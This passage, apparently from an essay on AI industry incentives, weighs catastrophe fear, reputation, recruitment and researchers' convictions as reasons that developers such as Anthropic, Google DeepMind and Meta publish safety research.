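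Fear of a catastrophe is consistent with the kinds of work that developers release. A testing tool makes a rival's model safer without making it much better at writing software. But a developer interested only in its reputation would choose the same projects, because releasing them gives rivals little commercial advantage. The two motives lead to more distinct predictions about which developers will publish most, and how much a developer would lose in a catastrophe predicts this poorly. Even excluding the businesses that would survive a catastrophe, Alphabet and Meta probably had more at stake than Anthropic in 2025, yet Anthropic published twice as many papers as Google DeepMind and 20 times as many as Meta.

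The desire to attract recruits and build a good reputation explains that ranking better. Anthropic markets itself on safety, and Lazzaro (2024) suggested that doubts about OpenAI's conduct might be helping Anthropic hire AI researchers. The claim that Google DeepMind withheld unflattering results also fits this explanation. OpenAI's admission about its training mistake and Anthropic's praise for a competitor's model fit less well, though a company can also earn respect by being candid.

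Researchers' own wishes probably matter at the companies that employ many of them. They would explain why safety papers kept coming from Google DeepMind under stricter rules, and why Brundage left OpenAI. They can explain the difference between companies only if we also consider whom each company hires. DeepSeek's researchers publish detailed papers on how they train their models, but none of these papers appears in the count of safety research. A company whose leaders worry about catastrophe will hire people who share the worry and want to publish, so much of what looks like a concern for recruitment may come from the leaders' convictions.

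On balance, the record suggests that developers released this work for private returns and out of conviction, and that the low cost of sharing finished work helped. None of these releases gave competitors an obvious commercial advantage, so none tested whether a developer would give up substantial business to make its rivals safer. The 2017 paper on human feedback did help competitors, but it came out before there was a chatbot market to lose.
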